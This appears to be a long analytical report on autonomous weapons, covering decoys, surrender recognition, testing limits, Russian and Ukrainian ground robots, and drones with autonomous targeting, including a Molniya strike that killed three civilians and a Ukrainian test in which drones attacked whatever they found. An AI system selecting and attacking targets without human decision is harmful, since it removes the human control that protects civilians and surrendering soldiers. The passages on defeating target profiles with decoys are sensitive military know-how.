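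A decoy works by making the machine mistake it for a target. A dummy tank needs to reproduce only the features in the weapon's target profile, which is usually much simpler than a real tank. Adding conditions to the profile, such as requiring both the right shape and the right heat, makes decoys harder to build but real targets easier to miss. Article 36 describes the same trade-off for profiles generally, with narrow profiles missing intended targets and crude ones matching other things. For example, a weapon that attacks the heat of vehicle engines will also attack civilian cars on the same road. An attacker fooled by a decoy usually wastes a munition, and if the enemy has placed the decoy near houses, the strike may also kill people.

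### Surrender, wounds and borrowed buses

An attack may be wrong even if the software labels every object correctly. The laws of war protect fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most such people carry no protective sign, so an autonomous weapon would have to recognise their condition from video or infrared images.

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) is more hopeful. It rates these recognition problems as ranging from easy to difficult, "but not impossible", and shows a standard detector picking out the markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. That example is an easy one, because the red cross has a fixed design and those who display it want to be recognised. Surrender is harder to recognise. A surrendering soldier may raise his hands, drop his rifle,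 wave a shirt or lie still, and a sniper may also lie still. Surrenders are also rare compared with the hours that soldiers spend walking and digging, so the base-rate problem applies again, this time to false detections of surrender. Software sensitive enough to catch nearly every surrender would probably also hold fire for many soldiers who weren't surrendering, and enemies would soon learn which pose stops it from firing.

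Timing adds to the difficulty. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, stresses that a person's status can change quickly before a strike. For example, a man who matched the target profile when the drone began its dive may raise his hands in surrender two seconds later.

Ordinary objects can also change status. A city bus becomes a military target while it carries troops to the front and stops being one after they get off. Its shape, heat and speed may be the same in both cases. The ICRC argues that such cases depend on subtle cues from the context, which generalized target profiles handle badly. A designer can avoid the problem by limiting the weapon to targets that are military by nature. According to the ICRC, armies mostly do this now, typically using autonomous weapons against missiles,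 radars and warships in places without civilians.

### One mistake in many copies

A hundred drones running the same software may well all mistake the same tractor for a rocket launcher. Soldiers make mistakes too, but they will not all make the same one. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington research institute CNAS, warned that a fault shared by all weapons of one type could make large numbers of them fail at once, possibly against their own side. A human in the loop has a chance to stop a faulty weapon after its first bad request, but an autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

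Shared software also makes a second opinion less useful. Two sentries who identify a vehicle independently can check each other, but a second drone with the same network, viewing the vehicle from the same side, mostly repeats the first drone's result. A different sensor or a network with different training gives a better check, though two networks trained on the same images may have learned the same shortcut. Shared software does make faults easier to fix, because engineers can correct every copy with a single update once they find the problem.

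### The limits of testing

An army would like to find such faults before the enemy does, but the number of possible situations makes this difficult. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested nine kinds of disturbance at three strengths, one at a time. With the clear images, that made 28 conditions for each detector and image collection. In war, disturbances such as smoke, dusk and rain can occur together. If each of the nine can be absent or present at any of the three strengths, there are 262,144 combinations, without counting differences in terrain, distance, vehicle or the behaviour of people nearby.

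A classifier's average accuracy over a few conditions can obscure large differences between them. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at TNO ran a general-purpose image classifier on 289 images of military vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It labelled 81% correctly in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third, and the researchers linked the differences to video quality. A tester who had only the first and third videos might have approved the classifier without knowing that it could mislabel more than half the vehicles in other footage of the same war.

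A buyer cannot assume that the detector that does best in one test will do best in the next. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of detectors that look for landmines on the ground, found that their ranking changed when the test moved from familiar conditions to new ones. Larger models were not consistently more robust to the change than smaller ones. Liezenga and colleagues found that larger models scored higher on their military footage, so size seems to help sometimes, but not reliably.

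Measuring a low error rate takes many trials, even when the conditions stay fixed. If a turret makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate under those conditions is below one in 1,000. A turret with an error rate just below that limit could still wrongly flag nearly one person a day on a road that 1,000 people use daily. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so an hour of footage provides far fewer independent trials than frames.

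In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2021) concluded that autonomous systems in war will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". He reasoned that battlefield data will differ from the data used in development and testing in ways nobody can list in advance. His conclusion seems right for weapons that must recognise people or vehicles on land, but it applies less to a gun like Phalanx, which has few kinds of target and is surrounded mostly by sea and sky.

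A partial remedy is to have the weapon check its own conditions. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) discusses software that monitors a deployed network and raises an alarm when incoming images stop resembling the training data. A weapon could hold fire when this happens. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest a simpler check for darkness, since an aircraft can measure the light around it directly. But a monitor also has a threshold, so it can miss real shifts and raise false alarms. It is least likely to help with a good decoy, which is made to resemble the training data.

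### Learning after deployment

Vinaykumar and Kamasani tried to reduce the failures in the dark by training the detectors on images with the milder levels of darkness, then repeated all the tests. At the darkest level, which they had kept out of the training, the three detectors now found 6%, 12% and 19% of the people instead of none. Across the 24 conditions with other disturbances, one detector improved slightly on average, one got slightly worse, and the third got noticeably worse in 17. On the real night images, the one detector they tried went from 2 finds out of 759 to 4.

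Liezenga and colleagues found a similar trade-off. After further training on civilian drone footage, their best detector's score rose from 18.7 to 25.8 on aerial views but fell from 29.7 to 21.9 on views from the ground. In both studies, people chose the new images, labelled them correctly and then measured the drop in performance.

Kalashnikov's claim of a constantly updated target database might suggest that the turret learns on guard duty. A turret that did so would have none of those protections. Nobody would be there to correct its labels, so it might train on its own mistakes and make them with higher confidence. An enemy could also deliberately feed it misleading examples. Its acceptance tests would no longer apply, and the ICRC counts weapons whose functioning changes in this way after activation among those whose effects a user cannot predict. If each turret learned separately, they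 would become different systems, and testing one would reveal little about the rest.

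## Russian robotic ground vehicles in trials and in war

Kalashnikov offered its gun stations for vehicles as well as fences. Putting a gun on a vehicle adds driving to the human tasks engineers can automate. Soldiers and newspapers call nearly all such vehicles robots, although a person with a screen and a controller drives most of them and fires their guns.

### Driving, searching, aiming and firing

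The crew of a tank drives it, picks the route, looks for targets, aims the gun and fires. Designers of a robotic vehicle can give any of these jobs to software and leave the others to a remote crew. Driving software keeps the vehicle out of ditches, and route-finding software picks a route to a point an operator has marked. Target-detection software marks possible targets on the operator's screen, and aiming software keeps the gun on the one the operator chooses. A vehicle with all four kinds of software is still not an autonomous weapon, because a human chooses the target and fires.

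*The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey et al., 2021) explains that Russian planners expected a robot's awareness, movement and use of weapons to reach different levels of autonomy. They were most reluctant to hand over the decision to fire. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021) cites two Russian military analysts who wrote in 2019 that only a human using remote control could decide to open fire. It also describes Unikum, a Russian system that can control ten robots at once. Unikum sends the robots to good positions and searches for targets, but an operator remains responsible for each attack.

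Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, found a prevalent view in the Russian military that an operator should stay in the decision cycle, but also predictions from some in Russia that total autonomy in war was inevitable.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is another Kalashnikov product, a tracked vehicle that looks like a small tank. It weighs 12 tonnes and can reach about 35 km/h on a road, according to UNITED24 Media's *From Hype to Humiliation*. It has a 30 mm cannon and a 7.62 mm machine gun, and can also carry anti-tank missiles or thermobaric rockets, which kill by blast and heat. Its designers meant it to scout and to give infantry fire support, in teams of three or four vehicles. Bendett (2018) writes in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* that it was meant to work up to three kilometres from its operator, or six for a team.

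Russia tried the vehicle in the Syrian war. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at the Russian defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg. The blog btvtinfo (2019) published an English rendering of a page of his report, which gives these figures:

| Part | What Anisimov reported |
|---|---|
| Radio control | Steady control at 300–500 metres on average, among low-rise buildings |
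| Lost control | 17 losses of up to one minute and 2 of up to an hour and a half |
| Sensors | No identification of targets beyond 2 km; two failures of the thermal sight |
| Cannon | Six delays and one failure; no firing on the move |
| Missiles | Eight faults in the launch circuits |
| Running gear | Unreliable rollers and suspension springs |

The vehicle had no stabilisation to hold the cannon and its sights steady over bumps, so it could fire only from a standstill. The gunners worked from monochrome, low-resolution screens. One optical station, meant to spot the enemy's sights and binoculars, failed to find them and produced a lot of interference.

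The short radio range undermined the idea behind the vehicle more than any other problem. At 300 to 500 metres, it was between a tenth and a sixth of the intended three kilometres and put the crew within reach of ordinary rifles. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* points out that enemy fire would probably reach the control vehicle at that distance. The figure is an average for one kind of terrain, though, so the Uran-9's range may have been longer in the open.

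The 19 losses of control are harder to judge because the published accounts give neither the number of vehicles nor the hours they operated, so nobody can calculate a rate. Bendett concluded that the losses made the vehicle practically useless in battle. An occasional minute without control might be tolerable, but an hour and a half would leave an armed vehicle stranded where the enemy might capture it.

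Anisimov concluded that such vehicles could not yet perform their tasks in conventional combat and expected this to remain true for 10 to 15 years, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*. Until then, he recommended using them once, preferably from a fixed position, alongside other troops and with repair crews nearby. He also warned that a distant operator may struggle to understand what is happening around the vehicle, and that telling friend from foe remained a problem.

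His findings deserve a good deal of trust, because a researcher at the ministry buying such vehicles had little reason to exaggerate their faults. But almost every later article about the trial repeats his report, so those articles don't independently confirm it.

In Syria the remote crew chose the Uran-9's targets and fired its weapons. Few of the vehicle's reported faults involved artificial intelligence, because it had very little. The strongest hint of more autonomy comes from a leaked report by the British arms company BAE Systems. Overt Defense's *Russia's Killer UGV "Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks"* (2019) quotes the report on the vehicle's "limited ability to detect, identify and engage enemy forces" without manual direction. Overt Defense presented this as a failing that appeared in Syria, while UNITED24 Media used nearly the same words in a list of technical details, where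 they read like a modest feature. Neither version is evidence that a Uran-9 ever fired at a target it had chosen.

In January 2019 Vladimir Dmitriev, by then the head of Kalashnikov, announced that the army had nonetheless accepted the Uran-9 for service and that the first production batch was nearly complete, according to Military Periscope (2019). The vehicle appeared in the Zapad-2021 exercise, but Russia has apparently kept it out of the war in Ukraine. Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet* says the research group StateWatch found 32 models of Russian ground robot in 2026 and documented at least 20 of them in combat use, but the Uran-9 had not appeared at the front.

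### Marker and the promise to hunt tanks

Marker came closer to autonomy. Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, a state body similar to the Pentagon's DARPA, developed it with the company Android Technologies to test computer vision, self-driving and the control of groups of robots. It weighs about three tonnes, and by early 2023 only five existed. In a 2021 experiment, several Markers drove themselves through forest to a preset destination.

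Under the original concept, an operator would designate the target, and Marker would choose the route and the best weapon. Thomas calls this design fully autonomous, but under the definitions governments use, a human would still have the most important role, designating the target.

In early 2023, shortly after Western countries agreed to give Ukraine Abrams and Leopard tanks, Dmitry Rogozin told the state news agency RIA Novosti that four Markers would go to the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, to destroy them. Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency, had taken up a role in the war. *Russia Readying Tank-Killing Robots for Donbas, Claims Former Space Chief*, in The Defense Post, reports his claim that the vehicle could recognise these tanks from a catalogue of images and strike them automatically, which would make it an autonomous weapon.

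On 2 February he announced that the four robots had arrived. Ukrainska Pravda's *Former head of Russian Space Corporation sends Russian combat "robots" to Donbas* (2023) quotes him as saying that his team was "starting to download target images", working out algorithms and installing anti-tank weapons. The robots he had advertised as tank-killers therefore still lacked target images and anti-tank weapons. Even a complete set of images would not have been enough, because detectors perform badly on camouflaged vehicles and unfamiliar ground.

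Two days later Ukraine's National Resistance Center disputed that the robots had even arrived. Espreso's *Russian statements on Marker combat robots in Donbas refuted* (2023) reports the centre's finding that Rogozin's video showed a garage near a university building in Taganrog, Russia. The centre belongs to one side in the war, but it gave more evidence than Rogozin did by naming a specific place.

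Samuel Bendett, writing in the Modern War Institute's *Bureaucrat's Gambit*, could not tell whether the planned test would use remote control, an operator approving each shot, or an operator who could only veto the machine's choice. He suspected that self-promotion was part of the motive. There is no publicly known footage of a Marker in combat, and no publicly known case of one destroying a tank. Rogozin's claims probably describe a plan that never reached combat.

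### Cheap vehicles with distant drivers

The vehicles that did reach the front in numbers are much simpler. Aerial drones made it deadly to walk or drive near the front line, and by 2024 both armies needed another way to bring up ammunition and evacuate the wounded. According to The Insider, Ukraine had companies of ground-robot operators in the first half of that year, and Russia began catching up considerably later. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that Ukrainian industry delivered 2,000 ground vehicles to front-line units in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, or about 800 a day.

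In both armies, most of these machines are light logistics vehicles weighing less than a tonne, according to European Security & Defence's *The Emerging Role of UGVs* (2026). Large mission totals are therefore a poor measure of how often robots fight. The logistics vehicles still carry only a small part of what the armies consume.

Russia's most common robotic ground vehicle seems to be the Kuryer ("courier"), which is small and tracked. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) describes versions with a machine gun or an automatic grenade launcher, and others that lay or clear mines. Russian propagandists claim that the army has received thousands. Janes, a publisher of military reference works, describes an antenna for remote control and a day-and-night camera for the operator. On this evidence, a human chooses the Kuryer's targets and fires its weapons.

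In an early attack with armed robots near Bakhmut, reported in March 2024, Russian units sent forward at least two small tracked vehicles with grenade launchers, and the attack failed, according to Charter 97's *Russia Fails First Robotic Ground Assault*. The Russian government later claimed a successful assault in the Zaporizhzhia region, in which one robot blew up an obstacle, a Kuryer drove through and fired grenades at the Ukrainians behind it, and a second Kuryer laid mines against a counterattack. Trench Art, a newsletter on military affairs, calls this assault "purported". There is better evidence for a smaller action on the Sumy front. In November 2025 Russian media released footage of a Kuryer firing thermobaric munitions at a tree line there, and Army Recognition's *Russia fields Courier UGV armed with Shmel thermobaric rocket module* describes the footage as verified.

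Ukraine's best-known case is a Droid TW 12.7, a ground robot with a machine gun, which defended a road junction for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Aerial drones watched the approaches, and when they confirmed a threat, an operator about ten kilometres away fired the gun, as an army spokesperson explained in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The robot drove out each day and withdrew to cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, so it was not on guard around the clock. The spokesperson also said it stopped every attempted breakthrough, but the army is the only source for that claim.

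This was close to what Anisimov had recommended in 2018. The robot fought from a more or less fixed position, alongside other forces, with regular chances for repair. The greatest difference was the distance to the operator, which was at least twenty times what the Uran-9 managed in Syria. Armed robots seem to have improved more since then through better communications than through any progress in letting them choose targets.

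Reuters reporters visiting NC13, a Ukrainian ground-robot unit, watched operators in a command centre spray a tree line with a vehicle's machine gun while looking at a black-and-white video feed. Their article, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, mentions at least two Russians who surrendered to the unit's vehicles. A person watching the video could recognise those surrenders much more easily than software could.

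Some newer Ukrainian robots have software that looks for targets. According to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, the manufacturer DevDroid has added AI-assisted detection, with thermal and other cameras, to help the operator notice people at longer range. This automates the search, but a human still chooses the target and fires. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) likewise found that autonomy in these vehicles mostly consisted of tasks such as highlighting enemy positions.

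### When the link drops

A ground vehicle loses its radio link more easily than a drone high in the air, because hills and buildings block the signal. Enemies also jam it. Some Russian Kuryers now trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, but the cable limits the vehicle's range, and shrapnel or rough ground can cut it.

Ukraine relies heavily on Starlink, the American satellite internet service. In *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026), Robert Tollast of the British research institute RUSI argues that Starlink's rapid switching between frequencies made recent robot attacks possible. Starlink has blocked Russian military use since February 2026, and Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to jam it. Ukrainian crews still need radio backups and airborne relays in case the satellite link fails.

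Designers must decide what a vehicle does when every link fails. The simplest choice is to stop, but that leaves the vehicle in the open. With driving software, it could return to cover or carry on to its destination. This would have helped with most of the Uran-9's lost contacts in Syria, which lasted a minute or less. During a break of an hour and a half, however, a vehicle could keep fighting only if it chose its own targets. Lost links therefore give designers a reason to automate driving first, and then targeting if breaks are long and the army needs the gun to keep firing.

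Tollast expects Ukraine to work hard on full autonomy for ground vehicles and probably to achieve it at scale. Ukrainian officers have insisted that soldiers will remain part of the decision. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill because children and elderly people still live in the areas where the army fights. That is a serious reason, but keeping soldiers involved has been easier while Starlink works. Armies have already gone further toward autonomy with aerial drones.

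### Mud, money and enemy drones

Self-driving is harder on a battlefield than in a city, which has lanes and traffic rules. Noone notes that even the latest machine vision has trouble with the churned-up ground between the Ukrainian and Russian lines. Ground robots have mechanical limits that better software would not remove. Their wheels and tracks get stuck where infantry can climb, jump and wade, and no robot in this war can clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can. They also run out of battery power and ammunition quickly.

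Autonomous driving needs a lot of computing power. Putting the computer in the vehicle raises the vehicle's price, while putting it elsewhere makes the vehicle depend again on the communications link that autonomy was supposed to replace.

Price matters because many vehicles never arrive. The Lowy Institute quotes a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. If every failed trip meant losing a vehicle, each arrival would require five vehicles on average. Those five would cost $50,000 to $150,000 at the usual price of $10,000 to $30,000 each given by Washington Technology. Adding $10,000 of sensors and computers to each vehicle would add $50,000 per arrival, unless it helped more vehicles get through.

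Whether autonomy would help Russian ground vehicles depends on why they fail, and enemy drones are a major cause. Near Pokrovsk, Russian operators drove a Kuryer with a grenade launcher across open ground and waited for a chance to fire. A Ukrainian drone crew on patrol saw it, and a small attack drone destroyed it, according to Censor.NET's *In Pokrovsk direction, Ukrainian defenders destroy occupiers’ combat robot "Kuryer"*. Software for autonomous driving or firing would not have hidden the vehicle from the drone crew.

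Remote-controlled ground robots can win when aerial drones support them. Noone reports that north of Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine, operators of three aerial drones and two ground vehicles with heavy machine guns killed five Russian soldiers positioned in a few small buildings, without any Ukrainian infantry. A much larger attack failed in the autumn of 2026. Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them, Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Axe thinks the defeat will matter little, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of these machines and a later wave may succeed.

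## Drones that attack without a further human decision

Aerial drones have gone further than ground vehicles towards selecting their own targets. Jamming, the usual explanation, cannot be the only one, because ground vehicles lose their radio links even more easily. A ground vehicle that loses contact can stop and wait for the signal to return, but a drone has to keep flying, and if the link drops during its final dive, it will hit something or miss within seconds. Software that can finish an attack unaided is therefore more useful in the air than on the ground.

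The technology is also cheap. The Nvidia Jetson Orin, the computer that investigators keep finding in Russian drones, is a civilian module that costs several hundred dollars, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Much of the software is free. Ukrainian drones that steer themselves on the final approach mostly use algorithms derived from open-source models, according to Breaking Defense (2025). An attack drone destroys itself anyway, so its owner usually loses little if it chooses the wrong target, though the mistake may kill people on the ground.

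Flying also takes less computing than driving, because the air has no mud, ditches or fallen trees. But targets are no easier to recognise from above. Before further training, the best detector that Liezenga and colleagues tried did worse on aerial views than on ground views.

Jamming does not always push armies towards autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, reports that Russia and Ukraine both had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025, and turned instead to making more drones that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable.

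### Three grades of autonomy

Press reports use "AI drone" for machines that differ greatly in what they leave to a human. Three grades cover most of them.

| Grade | What a human chooses | What the software chooses | Does it meet the UN characterization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | A particular target | The path to that target | No |
| Area search | An area and a type of target | Which object of that type to attack | Yes |
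| Coordinated group | An area and types of target for the whole group | Which drone attacks which object | Yes, if no human assigns the targets |

With terminal guidance, the operator marks a tank on the video feed, and the drone keeps it in the centre of its view until impact. Recognition software may help the operator spot the tank, as speakers at a Washington event explained in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. The weapon would meet the characterization only if its designers let it look for another tank after losing the marked one.

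When a drone searches an area, no one has seen the specific target before the drone finds it. The Harpy has worked this way against radars for decades, and newer drones use cameras to search for vehicles or people.

Drones can coordinate their flight, staying in formation, keeping a set distance apart and arriving together, while humans choose every target. A group reaches the third grade only when its software also divides the targets among the drones, for example by sending one drone to each of four trucks.

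### Terminal guidance in the Ukraine war

Russia tried terminal guidance early, on its widely used Lancet loitering munition. The Institute for the Study of War reports faults in the Lancet-3's automatic lock-on mode in late 2023 and early 2024. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The footage doesn't show why it turned. Breaking Defense later described the feature as apparently abandoned. On this evidence, the Lancet attacked targets that humans had chosen.

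Ukraine caught up quickly. According to Breaking Defense, automatic final approach still did not work in early 2024 on the small, cheap drones that dominated the fighting, and Ukrainian developers had not yet produced the practical weapons they promised. Reports of working Ukrainian systems began to appear that autumn. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies sell the function as a separate module, made up of a small chip with software and sometimes a camera. An army can add the module to many kinds of drones it already has, from small ones flown through video goggles to long-range attack drones, instead of replacing them.

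According to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, such drones were increasingly common at the front by January 2026 and could target and attack independently "at the final stage". That qualifier matters because a drone that finishes an attack its pilot began is still in the first grade.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim about a drone of the second grade concerns the war in Libya in 2020. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of an arms embargo, described how forces of the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, defeated Khalifa Haftar's troops in the west of the country that year. The panel wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, as an example of the "lethal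 autonomous weapons systems" involved. It added that these systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

The panel's wording supports much less than the newspapers' claim that this was the first time a machine had hunted people on its own. It attributes the attacks to remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons and other loitering munitions, without separating what each did. A drone that does not *require* a link to its operator may still have had one. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which are mentioned directly before it, though the technology site The Verge read it as losses among his troops.

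The date of the episode is also uncertain. The Verge placed it in March 2020, when the Tripoli government announced its offensive. The panel identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya on 27 May, according to its table of embargo violations.

Specialists disagreed about how to read the passage. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study by Rešlová in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints The Verge's interviews with two of them. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was" doing so. He also pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

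The makers denied the story. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel until the drone strikes, according to EurAsian Times, which cites an interview in Nikkei Asia. İsmail Demir, a senior Turkish defence official, also insisted that the order to strike always comes through a clear chain, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. But STM had advertised that the drone's machine-learning software could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." In a 2025 STM press release, Güleryüz called a newer version of the Kargu "fully autonomous" but also said it had dived on its target "under operator control". The company evidently uses the word "autonomous" too loosely for its advertising or its denials to be strong evidence either way.

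*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes that it is impossible to say whether the drones used in Libya were autonomous weapons. If they only locked onto moving objects and followed them, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles. The panel's report is good evidence that Turkey supplied the Kargu-2, but weak evidence that the drone selected targets in Libya. It does not establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone without a human's approval.

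### The V2U

The evidence on Russia's V2U is better because Ukrainian specialists have taken captured ones apart. The V2U is a loitering munition that carries a 3.5 kg payload and can fly for up to an hour. Russia has probably used it since February 2025, and much more since that May, according to SMG Conferences' *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on Nvidia, Sony, Intel components*.

Ukraine's defence intelligence agency has described the V2U's main feature as the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). That would put the drone in the second grade. But its entry in Ukraine's database of captured weapons lists automatic targeting only as "possible".

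The caution makes sense because the camera and computer may be there for navigation. Ukrainian intelligence found a single satellite-navigation module in the V2U and inferred that Russia had largely given up on satellite signals because of Ukrainian jamming. Without those signals, a drone can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that the computer could also detect and attack Ukrainian forces if its developers had trained the software well enough, which nobody can tell from the hardware.

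CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 report by Kateryna Bondar, finds that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Bondar relies on two kinds of evidence. Ukrainian analysts found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the V2U, and the drones flew as if they were selecting targets themselves, including in places where jamming would have cut off a pilot. The missing parts rule out a pilot but not a target fixed before launch. However, a fixed target would not easily explain why a drone turns towards something it has just found.

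The V2U may also be an early step towards the third grade. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Russia has sent V2Us out in groups of two to about six, and Bondar describes coloured or patterned markings that let the drones coordinate by sight. Such markings could help drones stay together without radio, but they are not enough to show that the drones divide targets among themselves. There are no public figures for how often the V2U finds the right target, or any target.

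### The Geran drones

Geran is the Russian name for a family of long-range attack drones that began as copies of the Iranian Shahed. A basic model flies to coordinates that its crew entered before launch, so it does not need to recognize its target. A commentary in Breaking Defense (January 2025) reported that a Shahed factory in Russia had been stocked with thermal cameras, which would let the drones adjust their course in flight.

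Ukrainian intelligence later found an Nvidia computer in the wreckage of a Geran-2. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports only that the experts believed the computer made target recognition and terminal guidance possible. One Ukrainian military official went further about a related model, the MS001, calling it a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*.

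The first Shahed with a camera and an AI module confirmed in combat, on 19 June 2025, also carried a radio control system, according to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed*. This counts against the boldest reading, because a distant operator could have chosen the target and left only the last seconds to the software. Frontliner describes the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, as detecting and striking targets by itself. That would move the family into the second grade, but a wartime description of a new weapon is not evidence of how its crews use it.

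### The filling station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing model. Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that the drone had chosen its final target without a human pilot. Bondar told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

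Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, sets out the evidence:

- The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside, with no encryption. The stored files included pictures of the terrain, for navigation.
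- The code listed the kinds of object that the developers had trained the software to recognise and attack.

According to Ukrainian officials, Russian operators sent the drone to that particular filling station, and its software was supposed to pick out a target there, such as a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that before that could happen, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and detonated near people sheltering below.

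Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed that photographs showed its module, but they were of two other drones that had stayed largely intact. The newspaper published no picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Still, the evidence is much stronger than in Libya because it combines hardware, readable code and radio silence. The code in particular would be hard to explain if the drone only followed a map.

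It is less clear whether the drone was "fully autonomous", as several headlines put it. A human chose the filling station, so a Russian official could argue that the station was the target and the software only chose where to hit it, much as an anti-ship missile might aim for a certain part of a ship. The opposing argument is that the software had to identify, select and attack a tank with no operator able to intervene, which fits the United Nations characterization whatever instructions it had received. This second argument seems stronger, especially if the drone would have attacked any propane tank it found while searching. The published accounts of the code do not establish how widely it would have searched.

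The deaths occurred because the drone failed to steer around a building, so they are not evidence that the software mistook people for propane tanks. A pilot with a working video link might have avoided the wall, or turned away on seeing people below. The strike still would not have been harmless, because the operators had deliberately sent an armed drone to a filling station in a city.

Ukraine says Russia has tested autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Some exploded in the July attack and others failed to detonate, but no one has released the counts needed to calculate a success rate.

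### Ukraine's own tests

The earliest claimed killings by fully autonomous drones in this war were carried out by Ukrainian drones. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, had described a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew to the front in what he called "Terminator mode", with instructions to attack whatever they found in a set area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and treats it as unconfirmed.

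"Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. If he described it accurately, the weapon was of the second grade, with a very crude target profile, and would have had no way to spare a wounded soldier or a civilian who had stayed behind.

Kokhanovskyy's claim is believable but unproven. He said that the drones had no link and sent back no video, so the report that they killed soldiers must rest on something else, perhaps a surveillance drone or troops nearby. No footage from such a source has come to light. He also sells drones, and he spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. However, he said that his company had not repeated the trial, an admission that would be unusual in a sales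 pitch.

There is firmer evidence that Ukraine is still working on such weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in the summer of 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, nobody had reported deaths from the drones' attacks as of late August.

### Claims from other wars

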